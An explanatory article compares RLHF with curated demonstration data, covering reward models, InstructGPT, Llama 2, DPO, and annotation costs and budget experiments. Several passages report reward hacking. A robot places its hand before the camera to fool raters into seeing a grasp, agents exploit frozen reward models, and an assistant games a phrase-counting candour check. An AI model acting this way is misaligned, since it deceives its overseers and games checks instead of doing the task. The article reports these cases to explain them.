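# Using human feedback for the parts of a reward that cannot be written as tests, and how it compares with curating data by hand

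## What human feedback adds to a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its outputs. In reinforcement learning, a system tries something, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts to earn more. For some tasks a programmer can easily supply the number, because games have scores and software either passes its tests or fails them. Nobody has a formula for many other qualities, such as tact or clarity, but most readers can pick the clearer of two explanations when they see both. RLHF uses this ability by training a model to predict people's judgements of outputs, then using the predictions as the reward.

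The method is best known for its use in the language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, say it has been decisive in steering these models towards what people want. Lambert (2025), in the introductory textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, counts it among the important tools for deploying the latest machine learning systems. The method is useful because, as Lambert puts it in a set of lecture slides, people can easily judge many objectives that they would struggle to write as an exact reward.

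In this field, the system being trained is called the policy, a word that originally meant a rule for choosing actions. A language model fits this definition because it gives each possible reply to a prompt a probability. Training makes the replies that earn more reward more likely.

### Tests, examples and judgements

Suppose a user asks a coding assistant for a function that merges overlapping bookings in a calendar, and the assistant returns the code with a short explanation. The user wants the code to work, and wants an explanation that a colleague could follow and that is candid about anything the assistant was unsure of. If the request didn't specify whether a booking that ends at noon overlaps one that starts at noon, and the assistant guessed, a good explanation would mention the guess.

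One way to tell the system what the user wants is to write a coded test, a program that scores an output without human judgement. Tests cover a good part of what the user wants, but they can't score the explanation.

| Quality wanted | Can a program check it? |
|---|---|
| The code runs without errors | Yes, by running it |
| The code gives correct results | Largely, with unit tests, which compare its results with known answers |
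| The code is fast enough | Yes, with a timer |
| The reply includes an explanation in the right format | Yes, with a format check |
| The explanation is clear | No, since clarity depends on what the reader knows and needs |
| The explanation dwells on the choices that matter | No, since somebody has to decide which choices matter |
| The doubt it expresses matches the real doubt | Only in fragments |

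The last row is less clear-cut than the others. If the assistant writes in its explanation that the function handles an empty calendar, a test can run the function on one. But a test like that can't reveal a doubt the assistant left out, unless the programmer thought of it beforehand.

Measuring something that usually goes along with clarity, such as length, does not close the gap, because an explanation can score well without being clear. If developers want concise explanations and deduct a point for every word, an empty explanation gets the highest score. If they also set a minimum of fifty words, any fifty words get the top score, so training does not favour fifty helpful ones. Measuring candour this way has the same problem. A program that counts phrases like "I am not certain" gives full marks to an assistant that adds the phrase to every reply, but the phrase then no longer helps the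 user decide which replies to double-check.

Word count becomes an unreliable measure of an explanation's quality once a system is trained to maximise the score, even though it might look sensible on existing explanations, where the rambling ones really are worse. Kaufmann and colleagues describe the general pattern, in which designers reward behaviour that normally accompanies the goal but has no value of its own, and learning systems exploit the difference. In their examples, some systems accumulate intermediate rewards without ever reaching the goal, and others quit a game early to avoid losing points.

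The developers could instead supply demonstrations, which are example answers or actions that a person produces for the model to imitate. Here a programmer would write both the function and a good explanation of it. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) would then train the model further to imitate such answers by raising the probability it gives to the programmer's words. Demonstrations are one kind of curated data, which includes any training examples that people write, select or correct before training. The main advantage of demonstrations is that a well-written explanation shows clarity without anyone having to define it.

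Demonstrations need somebody who can produce the desired behaviour, and for some tasks nobody can. A human operator may be unable to steer a robot with many joints and a body quite unlike a human one. Kaufmann and colleagues add that systems which infer their goal from demonstrations struggle to outperform the demonstrator, and that people often do not act as they would want a machine to act. Candour is also hard to teach by demonstration. A programmer who writes "I am not certain about bookings that touch" is reporting their own doubt. The model may have high confidence on that point and be wrong about another, so imitation can teach it how to phrase doubt without teaching it when to express doubt.

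The remaining option is to let the assistant answer and have people, called raters, judge its outputs. Raters usually compare two outputs for the same prompt and choose the better one. A rater who reads the assistant's reply can notice that it sounds confident about the noon bookings when it should not. Raters cannot read every reply that training generates, so developers use the judgements they do collect to train a reward model, which predicts how well people would rate an output. RLHF then trains the policy to raise that prediction. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) instead trains the policy directly on the comparisons, with no separate reward model.

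Lambert assigns preference tuning to RLHF, and tasks that a program can verify to a related method in which the program's check provides the reward. The two methods work together, and the coding assistant needs both.

### A backflip from 900 comparisons

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) made learning from comparisons practical for modern systems. They trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents, rather than language models, without showing the agents any score. Reinforcement learning often needs hundreds or thousands of hours of practice, which no person could watch and grade, so they asked people to judge a small sample of the behaviour and used a reward model to grade the rest.

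Three processes ran at the same time. The policy trained to maximize the reward that the current reward model predicted. The software took pairs of one- to two-second clips from this training and sent them to a rater, who picked the better clip, declared a tie or marked the pair as impossible to compare. The reward model was updated to fit the choices collected so far. The gap between the rewards of two clips predicts how often a person will prefer one of them, just as the gap between two chess players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other. The researchers also assumed that raters answer at random one time in ten, because people make mistakes even on easy pairs.

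"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" asked people to compare clips rather than score them, because people found it much easier to be consistent when comparing. To learn more from each answer, it trained several reward models at once and picked the pairs on which their predictions differed most. This way of choosing pairs had mixed results, and on some tasks it made performance worse.

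Most raters were contractors with no knowledge of the algorithm. They received a one- or two-sentence description of each task, and those who judged Atari games first played the game for five minutes. Their instructions were to choose the clip "in which better things happen". They typically answered in three to five seconds.

Most of the experiments used tasks that already had a coded reward, which the researchers hid from the policy and used only to measure the outcome. On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 human comparisons brought the policy close to the level that ordinary reinforcement learning reached with the true reward. The seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 comparisons the policy improved substantially on most of them, but it never got past the first level of Q*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing to judge. On the driving game Enduro, the policy trained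 on human feedback did better than one trained on the game's own score with a comparable learning algorithm. Overtaking is hard to discover by chance, and the raters gave credit for any progress towards it. Each result with human raters comes from a single run, so small differences between the methods mean little.

Those tasks tested the method but could have been learned without it, whereas nobody had a reward for a backflip. The researchers gave the feedback themselves, and after 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour, a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper could do repeated backflips, landing upright each time. They taught another robot to run forward on one leg with 800 comparisons. In the game Enduro, they used about 1,300 comparisons to train a policy that kept level with the other cars much of the time, which the game's score does not reward.

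According to OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), Hopper went through about 70 hours of simulated experience, while the human evaluator spent under an hour. The robotics clips lasted 1.5 seconds, so 900 pairs come to 45 minutes of footage, or roughly 1% of that experience. Christiano and colleagues report that, over the whole study, less than 1% of the policy's interactions received human feedback and the reward model graded the rest.

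The announcement also describes a two-hour attempt to write a backflip reward by hand. The formula multiplies the speed of backward rotation by a factor that grows with the height of the body, the effort of the joints and the backward drift. The robot did flip, but the result was "a lot less elegant" than the one from human feedback. This is not very surprising, since no term in the formula measures smooth movement or a clean landing.

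This comparison covers a single task, and the people who judged the backflips' elegance had also invented the method. The hour of feedback doesn't include the time spent building the system that used it, and a few more hours on the formula might have produced a better flip. The comparison is still informative because even experts in reinforcement learning, who could recognize a good backflip, conveyed more of that knowledge by choosing between clips than by trying to write it down.

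Human feedback did not remove the loopholes, because a reward model also only approximates what people want. In one variation, Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons from simulated raters at the start of training. The policy for the table-tennis game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to extremely long rallies. People can also misjudge what they see. OpenAI reports that a robot meant to grasp an object instead placed its hand between the object and the camera, so it only appeared to be grasping the object. The team dealt with this by adding thick white lines to the picture, which helped the evaluators judge depth.

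Programs had learned from human evaluation before 2017. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) presented TAMER, a framework in which a trainer watches a program act and presses one of two keys to approve or disapprove. The program learns to predict the trainer's response and picks the action with the best prediction. Programs trained this way to play Tetris cleared about 66 lines a game by the third game. Christiano and colleagues later replaced the ratings with comparisons and taught behaviour that needs far more practice.

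### From judgements to a trained policy

Language models follow much the same procedure, with demonstrations added at the front. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set out the version that many later projects took as their model. They hired 40 contractors and turned GPT-3, a language model that merely continued text, into InstructGPT, which followed instructions. The steps were these:

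1. Contractors write demonstrations, and SFT trains the model to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 prompts.
2. The model produces several replies to the same prompt, and raters rank them. A reward model learns from the rankings to predict which reply a rater would prefer. This step used 33,000 prompts.
3. The policy, which starts out as the model from step 1, answers further prompts. The reward model scores each reply, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy towards replies with higher scores. This step used 31,000 prompts and needed no new human judgements.
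4. Developers can then collect comparisons of the improved policy's replies, train a new reward model and repeat the cycle.

A reward model of this kind reflects the preferences of particular people. Ouyang and colleagues say that InstructGPT follows the stated preferences of their contractors and researchers, rather than human values more broadly.

For the coding assistant, step 3 would add unit tests. They would score each reply's code while the reward model scored its explanation, and the policy would train on both scores together. The programmers would have to divide their time between writing demonstrations for step 1 and ranking replies for step 2.

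## Why judging outputs is thought cheaper than curating examples

Meta faced the same choice on a much larger scale when it built Llama 2, a family of language models released in 2023. In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) recall that many of them first preferred demonstrations, because a written answer gives the model a denser signal than a choice between two answers, and because reinforcement learning had a reputation for instability. They set aside millions of examples from outside datasets, paid vendors for fewer but more careful ones, and saw a clear improvement. They then compared 180 of the handwritten answers with answers from the model trained on them, and found that the model's were often about as good. This suggested that they could move annotators from writing answers to comparing them. They stopped at 27,540 demonstrations and went on to collect 1,418,091 comparisons,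 about 51 for every demonstration.

The team later described reinforcement learning as highly effective, "particularly given its cost and time effectiveness". This is one team's experience, and they did not test spending the same money on more demonstrations. The wider case for feedback rests on several separate arguments of varying strength. Most of the evidence dates from 2018 to 2023 and comes from systems far weaker than those of 2026, so it explains why laboratories adopted feedback better than it predicts what feedback would add today.

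### Judging is easier than producing

Touvron and colleagues point out that people can criticize art without being able to paint. They also suspect that annotators differ more in how they write examples than in how they compare outputs.

How much easier judging is depends heavily on the task. Christiano and colleagues' raters needed only seconds to compare two video clips. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), raters compared short summaries of Reddit posts. About 65,000 comparisons took thousands of hours, or at least a couple of minutes each. The raters went through paid training, and before reading a post they wrote down what they understood from each summary, which exposed ambiguities they might otherwise have missed. Even so, two raters who judged the same pair agreed only 72% of the time. In one hard case, a woman had posted that she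 was anxious about shopping for a wedding dress without her mother. One summary got a detail wrong, the other was accurate but missed the point, and the raters split four to three.

Judging also gets harder when the two outputs are close in quality, which probably happens more often as a policy improves. The researchers on the summary project agreed with each other about 80% of the time when comparing an early model's summary with one written by a person, but only about 65% of the time when comparing two summaries from the same policy after reinforcement learning. Similarly, the Llama 2 reward model for helpfulness picked the rater's choice in 80.7% of pairs where the rater had called one answer "significantly better", but in only 54.7% of pairs where the difference was negligible, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Judging is also hard when errors aren't obvious. A rater who wants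 to know whether a function mishandles a booking that starts at noon, just as another ends, may have to redo much of the programmer's work.

For some tasks, producing examples is quicker than judging outputs. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents on nine Atari games with the scores hidden. An expert game tester supplied between three and nine demonstrations of each game, and the agents also learned from up to 6,800 comparisons of clips lasting under two seconds. At the study's rate of 750 comparisons an hour, the full set takes about nine hours. The demonstrations for each game took only 12 to 84 minutes to play, not counting the time the tester had spent learning to play well. Each comparison also gives the system very little information, and Ibarz and colleagues estimated the total at a few hundred bits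 per hour of a person's time.

People don't have to write every demonstration by hand. *Investigating Public Fine-Tuning Datasets* (Ma, Li and Shang, 2024) lists 23 public datasets of demonstrations, and people wrote both the instructions and the answers in only about five. Others contain conversations that chatbot users chose to share, or instructions and answers that a model wrote. Some alternatives to feedback therefore cost very little, although Touvron and colleagues found that many outside datasets lacked the quality and variety needed to train a chatbot.

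### A reward model reuses each judgement

A reward model trained on one set of human comparisons can score many new outputs, whereas a demonstration shows one good answer to one prompt. In the summary project, the reward model scored all of the million summaries that the policy wrote during each main training run, about 15 for every comparison the raters had made. In the Atari experiments, the comparisons covered at most 340,000 of the 50 million steps that an agent played, or less than 1%.

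The reward model can also work on a related task. Stiennon and colleagues trained theirs only on Reddit summaries, then tested it on summaries of news articles. The larger version matched the raters' choices 66.5% of the time, almost as often as the raters matched each other (66.9%).

When Ouyang and colleagues built InstructGPT, they got more comparisons from each reading by having raters rank between four and nine replies to a prompt at once. Four replies make 6 pairs and nine make 36, so the 33,000 prompts yielded somewhere between 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons. But pairs from the same ranking overlap heavily, so 36 of them probably provide much less information than 36 separate judgements. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, fitting its training data at the expense of new cases. They avoided this by processing all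 the pairs from each prompt together.

Reusing judgements in this way saves human time but takes more computation. For the largest InstructGPT model, reinforcement learning took about 12 times as much computation as training on demonstrations, though both took under 2% of the computation used in GPT-3's original training.

A reward model can score any number of outputs, but the information in those scores is limited. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) cites the data processing inequality, a result from information theory which states that processing data can lose information about its source but never add any. A score for a new summary is extrapolated from comparisons that raters have already made, so it can be wrong, and it becomes less reliable as the policy's outputs move away from those the raters saw. Stiennon and colleagues pushed one policy so far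 towards high scores that the scores became negatively correlated with the raters' preferences.

### Comparisons also show what to avoid

Stiennon and colleagues note that SFT does not distinguish between a serious error, such as an invented fact, and a harmless one, such as a different synonym. It also teaches the model to imitate weak demonstrations along with strong ones. Touvron and colleagues saw that even when annotators were proficient, the model also learned from their worst answers. When annotators compared answers instead of writing them, the reward model soon learned to give such answers low scores.

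Ready-made examples can be worse than they look. One standard dataset pairs CNN and Daily Mail articles with "highlights" from the two news sites, which are used as model summaries. When Stiennon and colleagues had raters score summaries on a seven-point scale, the highlights averaged 5.54. The first three sentences of the article averaged 6.23, or 5.68 after an adjustment for their greater length. The researchers then examined 20 cases in which raters strongly favoured the opening sentences. Thirteen of the highlights left out a key point, and ten contained information that was not in the article. A model that imitated this dataset perfectly would make both kinds of error.

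A careful curator could also have found these faults by reading the examples and throwing out the bad ones. Curating and judging overlap more than the usual contrast suggests. In its early rounds of RLHF, the Llama 2 team had the model write several answers to each prompt, kept the one with the highest reward and fine-tuned the model on it, much as it would have on an answer written by a person. The rejected answers affected only the selection, and the policy never trained on them.

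Developers can also make negative examples without asking a rater, by pairing a demonstration with the model's own attempt and assuming the demonstration is better. Ibarz and colleagues added 1,000 such pairs to their initial 500 comparisons. This helped in three games where rewards are hard to find, but it hurt in Breakout, where the demonstrator had played badly. For language models, Swamy and colleagues examined a variant of a method called SPIN, which trains the policy directly on pairs of this kind. They proved that the variant's updates are on average identical to those of plain SFT, so the extra negative examples add nothing in that case.

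### Feedback follows the model's own mistakes

People often write demonstrations before anyone knows what the model will get wrong. Sun and van der Schaar (2025) explain in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* that a policy that learns only from a fixed set of demonstrations cannot explore behaviour outside that set, which can keep it from improving on the demonstrations. Raters usually compare outputs from the model in training or a recent version, so they spend their time on problems the model has. If the coding assistant keeps hiding its guess about noon bookings, a hundred excellent demonstrations of other functions might not address that problem.

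Ibarz and colleagues froze the reward models from their successful runs and used them to train new agents from scratch. None of the nine games showed a significant improvement, although a finished reward model ought to make a game easier to learn. The results were much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, because the agents found behaviour that earned a high predicted reward but a low true score. When new comparisons kept arriving during training, clips of such behaviour lost the comparisons, and lasting exploitation appeared only with the frozen reward models.

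This benefit lasts only while the judgements are recent. The Llama 2 team collected comparisons every week and considered it important to gather new ones before each round of training, because a reward model can quickly lose accuracy on the outputs of a newer version of the chat model. A good demonstration, by contrast, stays good whichever model learns from it. Older comparisons kept some value, since the team left public comparisons of other models' outputs in the mix and saw no harm from them. The third version of the chat model, which learned only from samples of the second, got worse at writing rhyming poems, and the team fixed this by bringing back the best samples from earlier versions.

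Once developers know about a weakness, they can also write demonstrations that address it. The Llama 2 team collected 1,000 examples to teach the model how dates affect an answer, with questions such as how long ago Barack Obama became president. In dozens of manual tests, the model then handled dates well.

### Doing better than the people who supplied the data

Unlike a system that imitates examples, one that learns from people's judgements can outperform the demonstrator if people can recognize performance better than their own.

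In the Atari experiments, agents that learned from both demonstrations and comparisons beat imitation-only agents in every game except Private Eye. About 1,000 comparisons were enough in seven of the nine games. The demonstrator was harder to beat than the imitation-only agents, as the average scores in this table show. The agents in the table learned from the full set of comparisons, plus the automatic pairs described above.

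| Game | Demonstrator | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 4,100 |
| Breakout | 38 | 85 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 |
| Q*bert | 89,210 | 14,000 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 |

Ibarz and colleagues describe the agents as superhuman in Pong and Enduro. In Breakout, the agent's average score was also higher than the demonstrator's, but results varied widely between runs. The demonstrator was weak in all three games, and their Pong score of −8 means they usually lost. In games where the demonstrator was good, the agent scored well below them.

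A computer program also supplied the comparisons behind these scores, using the hidden game score. Contractors provided the comparisons in a smaller set of runs, and the agents trained on them did clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. In Pong and Breakout, the contractors valued hitting the ball more than scoring. The agent sometimes let the ball drop because the restart offered an easy hit.

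Agents trained on comparisons without demonstrations made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where an agent that starts by acting at random almost never does anything worth rewarding. In Q*bert, an agent with demonstrations and about 1,100 comparisons did better than one with 6,800 comparisons and no demonstrations. Adding demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. The Go program AlphaGo began with records of human games for a similar reason, since random play very rarely wins.

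The summary project offers stronger evidence, because people made the judgements. Raters compared each model's summaries with those the Reddit users had written. They preferred the model's summary 61% of the time for a model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) trained on feedback, but only 43% of the time for a model ten times larger that had only imitated the users' summaries. For a feedback model with 6.7 billion parameters, the figure was about 70%, and still about 65% after adjusting for its longer summaries. Length explained roughly a third of its lead over a supervised model of the same size.

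The feedback models did surpass the people whose summaries they were first trained on. But those people were Reddit users summing up their own posts, while the raters had training, detailed instructions and regular comments on their work. The experiment compares careful judgements with casual examples. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge that a fair test would have needed raters to spend a similar amount of time writing good summaries, which they call prohibitively expensive. They were objecting to the cost of a second dataset on the same scale, which does not show that an hour of writing summaries improves a model less than an hour of judging them.

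The best-known result comes from InstructGPT. Raters preferred the outputs of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. This shows that a small amount of human data can matter more than a hundredfold increase in size, but it does not isolate the effect of feedback, because GPT-3 had received no fine-tuning and InstructGPT had learned from both demonstrations and comparisons. In a closer test, at 175 billion parameters, raters preferred InstructGPT's outputs about 73% of the time to those of a model trained only on the demonstrations. The training comparisons clearly helped, but they required extra labour in addition to the demonstrations. InstructGPT, Llama 2 and the summary project all used demonstrations, so none of them shows that feedback alone is enough.

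InstructGPT also shows how much the choice of demonstrations matters. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on two large public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0, using about a million examples from each. Both models did slightly worse than the one trained on 13,000 demonstrations. The researchers attribute this to the high share of tasks in public collections that a program can mark, such as classification and question answering. Such tasks made up only about 18% of their customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

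### When a learned judge should beat imitation

If a reward model adds no information, it is puzzling that training one helps. Swamy and colleagues studied this by comparing two ways to use the same set of comparisons. RLHF first trains a reward model on them and then trains the language model against it, while DPO trains the language model on them directly.

They first proved that under ideal conditions the two routes end in the same place. Any policy implies a way of scoring outputs. If the policy π₀ gives an output y the probability π₀(y), its score can be the logarithm of that probability, log π₀(y). Leaving aside a correction for the starting model, DPO looks for the policy whose implied scores best predict the raters' choices. RLHF finds the best scores first and then looks for a policy π that maximizes the average score plus a bonus for variety, H(π). If the reward model can represent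 exactly the same scoring rules as the policy, its best scores are also log π₀(y), and the quantity to maximize is

E[log π₀(y)] + H(π) = −KL(π ‖ π₀)

where E is the average over outputs from π. The right-hand side is the negative of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far π is from π₀ and is zero only when they are identical. The maximum is therefore at π = π₀, the policy that DPO finds directly. In theory, the reward model is a detour.

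The two-stage route worked better when Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia, a series of open language models, to summarize Reddit posts. Both routes used the same starting model, comparisons and training algorithm. On the two-stage route, the policy wrote 25 summaries for each post, the reward model ranked them, and the policy trained on the best and the worst. This route had the higher win rate, as judged by the language model GPT-4o. An extra round of the same procedure even improved a policy that had already completed DPO, with no new comparisons.

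Several explanations failed to account for the whole gap. Nearly tripling the training data with new prompts barely raised the win rate, so the gap was not just a matter of extra samples making a good policy easier to find. Both methods also used the same penalty to keep the policy near its starting point in these experiments, so a difference in that constraint could not explain the gap.

The best-supported explanation is that recognizing a good output is often a simpler skill than producing one, and neural networks can learn simple rules from fewer examples. In a maze, for example, a judge only has to learn that a path should reach the exit without crossing a wall, while a policy has to learn which way to turn in every cell. A reward model can learn the simple rule from the comparisons. Reinforcement learning then only has to search among policies that do well under some simple rule, whereas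 DPO searches among all policies. A reward model much smaller than the policy selected good summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy, which supports this explanation for summaries.

On this account, the advantage should vanish when judging is as complicated as producing. The account concerns how much data a model needs to learn the judge's rule, not how quickly a person can apply it. Swamy and colleagues describe it as the hypothesis with the least evidence against it, and their controlled experiments compare RLHF with DPO on summaries, not RLHF with imitation of demonstrations. They expect similar reasoning to hold for SFT, and the idea has roots in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations and then trains a policy on it. If they are right, some of the benefit that people attribute to human feedback comes from the learned judge, which can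 also be trained on demonstrations.

For the coding assistant, the case for feedback would be stronger for some qualities than for others. A reward model may learn to recognize a clear explanation from relatively few comparisons, even though writing one is hard. But to recognize whether the assistant has admitted the right doubts, the reward model would have to identify where the code might fail, which may be about as hard as writing the code.

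## What the same budget buys in feedback and in curated data

Published prices for comparisons and written demonstrations differ only slightly, though comparisons should be much cheaper if judging is easier than writing. *Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) cites a 2021 estimate of $0.50 to $1.00 per demonstration and a 2024 report of $0.67 per comparison from Google Cloud's annotation service. The paper puts the ratio of demonstration cost to comparison cost between 2:1 and 1:1, but the cited prices give at most 1.5:1, and at $0.50 a demonstration is cheaper than a comparison.

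This ratio is rough. The 2021 estimate comes from a paper on building benchmarks, whose examples may be much shorter than a chatbot's answers. Several other projects give enough detail to work out a price:

- In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), fewer than 20 trained annotators compared outputs over about nine months, spending between ten seconds and five minutes on each pair.
- *OpenCUA* (2025) describes 22,000 demonstrations in which people carried out tasks on popular websites and applications, at about ten tasks an hour.
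- Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, took the $60,000 or more that an earlier project paid its crowdworkers and divided it by the roughly 39,000 to 45,000 items they produced.
- Lambert estimated in 2023 what the Llama 2 comparisons would have cost at market rates. One passage gives at least $8 million and another about $25 million.

| Kind of work | Price per item | Source |
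|---|---|---|
| Written example | $0.50–1.00 | Raghavendra and colleagues |
| Demonstration of a computer task | about $0.91 | *OpenCUA* |
| Comparison, small trained team | $0.10–0.70 | *Skywork-Reward-V2* |
| Comparison, Google Cloud's service | $0.67 | Raghavendra and colleagues |
| Comparison, crowdworkers | $1.30–1.55 | Banerjee and colleagues |
| Comparison for Llama 2 | about $6–18 | Lambert's estimate for the data of Touvron and colleagues |

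Prices vary far more among comparisons than between comparisons and demonstrations. The computer tasks were cheap because the work cost only about $9 an hour. The Llama 2 comparisons were probably expensive because they involved long conversations and commercial vendors.

### Expert work

Laboratories increasingly pay for expertise. Handshake is one of several companies that hire lawyers, doctors and people with PhDs to grade models' answers. Hornstein and Weinberg report in *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI* that Handshake's annualized revenue from AI training has risen from $550 million to nearly $1 billion. *Is Mercor the Future of the (White Collar) Gig Economy?* quotes hourly rates from a competitor's listings: $200 for physicians, $150 for finance experts, $90 to $150 for specialists in the programming tool Git, and $60 to $80 for biologists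 with PhDs.

At expert rates, a single item can cost more than a day of crowdwork. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), clinicians wrote rubrics, which are lists of criteria for scoring an output. Each accepted rubric took an average of 17.7 minutes, which costs $29.50 at $100 an hour. Expert work also needs checking. *ProfBench* (2025) describes a project that often paid specialists more than their profession's usual hourly rate, and reviewers still marked 41.4% of the specialists' criteria as needing improvement.

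The most expensive items are complete training tasks, which combine a prompt with a way to grade the result. Barber and Denain, who gathered information from 18 people in the industry for the research group Epoch AI, report typical prices of $200 to $2,000 per task in 2026. Much of the human effort goes into building tests and rubrics rather than writing or comparing answers.

None of these sources gives prices for expert demonstrations and expert comparisons side by side. When the same expert does both for an hourly fee, the price ratio equals the ratio of the times they take. Suppose an expert charges $100 an hour and needs half an hour to write an answer. That demonstration would cost $50 and a five-minute comparison about $8, a ratio of 6:1. If the expert had to check facts in both answers and the comparison took 20 minutes in total, it would cost about $33 and the ratio would fall to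 1.5:1.

### Costs that the unit price omits

Buyers also pay for judgements they cannot use. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), crowdworkers labelled whether the word "they" was singular or plural, at a nominal price of $40.98 per 100 examples. The researchers had to pay every worker but kept only some workers' answers, which raised the price to $93.33 per 100 usable examples. Local students, whom the researchers recruited more carefully, cost $68.75.

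Larger projects can lose money in more ways. *Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook on RLHF, describes a typical small vendor contract, worth about $500,000 and delivered in weekly batches over six weeks. The buyer and vendor first agree on detailed instructions. In high-demand areas such as mathematics and coding, the buyer has to reserve annotators weeks in advance. The first batches are mainly for calibration, and buyers should expect to throw away a larger share of them than of later ones. The aim is for the data to visibly improve the model by the fourth or fifth week.

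A team buying comparisons for the first time may not be ready to use them when they arrive. The contract continues anyway, so the team keeps paying for comparisons of outputs from models it has little confidence in. Unused comparisons also become less useful as the model changes. Lambert thinks laboratories have probably spent millions of dollars on comparisons that never influenced a final model, but gives no figure for the share wasted.

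Demonstrations can also be bad, but Lambert notes that buying them involves less time pressure, because SFT does not need outputs from the latest model. This difference can easily outweigh the gap in unit prices. If a team discards half its comparisons, each usable one costs $1.34 instead of $0.67, which is more than the top estimate for a demonstration.

### Splitting a fixed budget

Raghavendra and colleagues ran over 1,000 training runs to find out whether demonstrations or comparisons improve a model more for the same budget. They set budgets of 100 to 20,000 examples. Demonstrations made up all, three quarters, half, a quarter or none of each budget, and comparisons made up the rest. They trained each model on the demonstrations with SFT and then on the comparisons with DPO. Most of the runs used two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B.

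The four tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, giving helpful answers, following precise instructions and solving grade-school math problems. For the first two, GPT-4o compared the outputs with reference answers. Standard benchmarks measured accuracy on the other two.

With fewer than 1,000 examples, using only demonstrations worked best. As budgets grew, the best mixtures contained a larger share of comparisons. On every task except instruction following, 1,250 demonstrations and 3,750 comparisons did about as well as 15,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons. The larger set contained more of both, so the result mainly shows that the extra 13,750 demonstrations added little. They may even have made the later training on comparisons less effective.

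Training on comparisons alone went badly, especially in mathematics. Before any fine-tuning, the model often answered a problem with a single word or phrase and no steps. DPO penalizes the model for moving far from its starting point, which makes it hard to teach a very different style of answer. Weakening the penalty helped only slightly. Spending less than 10% of the budget on demonstrations first solved much of the problem and improved results on the mathematics benchmark by 15% to 20%. Even so, the best mixture for mathematics was only modestly better than demonstrations alone.

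These results assume that a demonstration and a comparison cost the same. For mathematics and instruction following, the researchers also redrew the results with a demonstration costing between a fifth of the price of a comparison and ten times that price. Demonstrations gave better results only when the budget was small or when they were much cheaper than comparisons.

The experiments leave out some strengths of feedback. All the comparisons came from fixed datasets, so nobody judged the mistakes of the model being trained, and no run used a reward model. But by using ready-made data, the researchers also avoided paying for vendors and discarded batches. Some labels, including all those for mathematics, came from a model instead of people. Every model had fewer than 10 billion parameters, so the 1,000-example threshold may not hold for the much larger models of 2026.

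Banerjee and colleagues also found that small numbers of human comparisons had little effect on the models. They assumed a price of $1.30 per comparison and used each one twice, first for SFT on the preferred answer and then for DPO on the pair. Budgets of $100 to $1,000 could buy 76 to 769 comparisons from HelpSteer3, a dataset of human comparisons of assistants' answers. Training on these left the models close to where they started, whereas 10,000 comparisons, costing $13,000, produced a clear improvement. Comparisons made by models did at least as well as human ones at every budget where the study tested both.

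Training Qwen2.5 7B on a small number of comparisons made its summaries worse. Before training, a language model acting as judge preferred Qwen's summaries to the reference ones 41% of the time. After training on 230 comparisons, that rate fell to 20%, and it did not recover until the researchers had used about 6,000 comparisons, worth $7,800.

This seems to conflict with Raghavendra and colleagues' runs, in which small sets of demonstrations succeeded. One possible reason is that someone who writes a demonstration is trying to produce a good answer, while the preferred answer in a comparison only has to be better than the alternative. Lambert points out that both answers can be wrong. The source of the preferences matters too. Banerjee and colleagues also tried a dataset of preferences inferred from Reddit votes, and training on it left all three of their models worse than before.

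### When a few examples are enough

Demonstrations have a particularly strong advantage when the goal is to capture one person's style. *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (Shaikh, Lam and colleagues, 2024) introduced DITTO, which needs fewer than ten demonstrations. After a brief round of SFT, DITTO pairs each demonstration with the model's own attempts, treats the demonstration as the better one, and trains on the pairs with DPO. The model then writes new attempts and the cycle repeats. A few of the pairs rank the model's later attempts above its earlier ones.

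In a study with 16 participants, each person supplied four emails and could edit drafts from GPT-4 to write them. They then compared emails written for new tasks without knowing which method produced each one. DITTO's emails won 68.8% of their comparisons. Ordinary SFT on the same four emails won 55.5%, and GPT-4 with a prompt the participant had refined won 46.9%.

To compare demonstrations with feedback, one of the researchers wrote four demonstrations and judged 500 pairs of outputs. DPO on pairs from the original model never reached the demonstrated style, probably because neither output in a pair resembled it. Even when the pairs came from a model already trained on the four demonstrations, 500 comparisons were not enough to match DITTO. At $0.67 each, those comparisons would cost $335. This test involved only one person, and Shaikh and colleagues describe it as preliminary.

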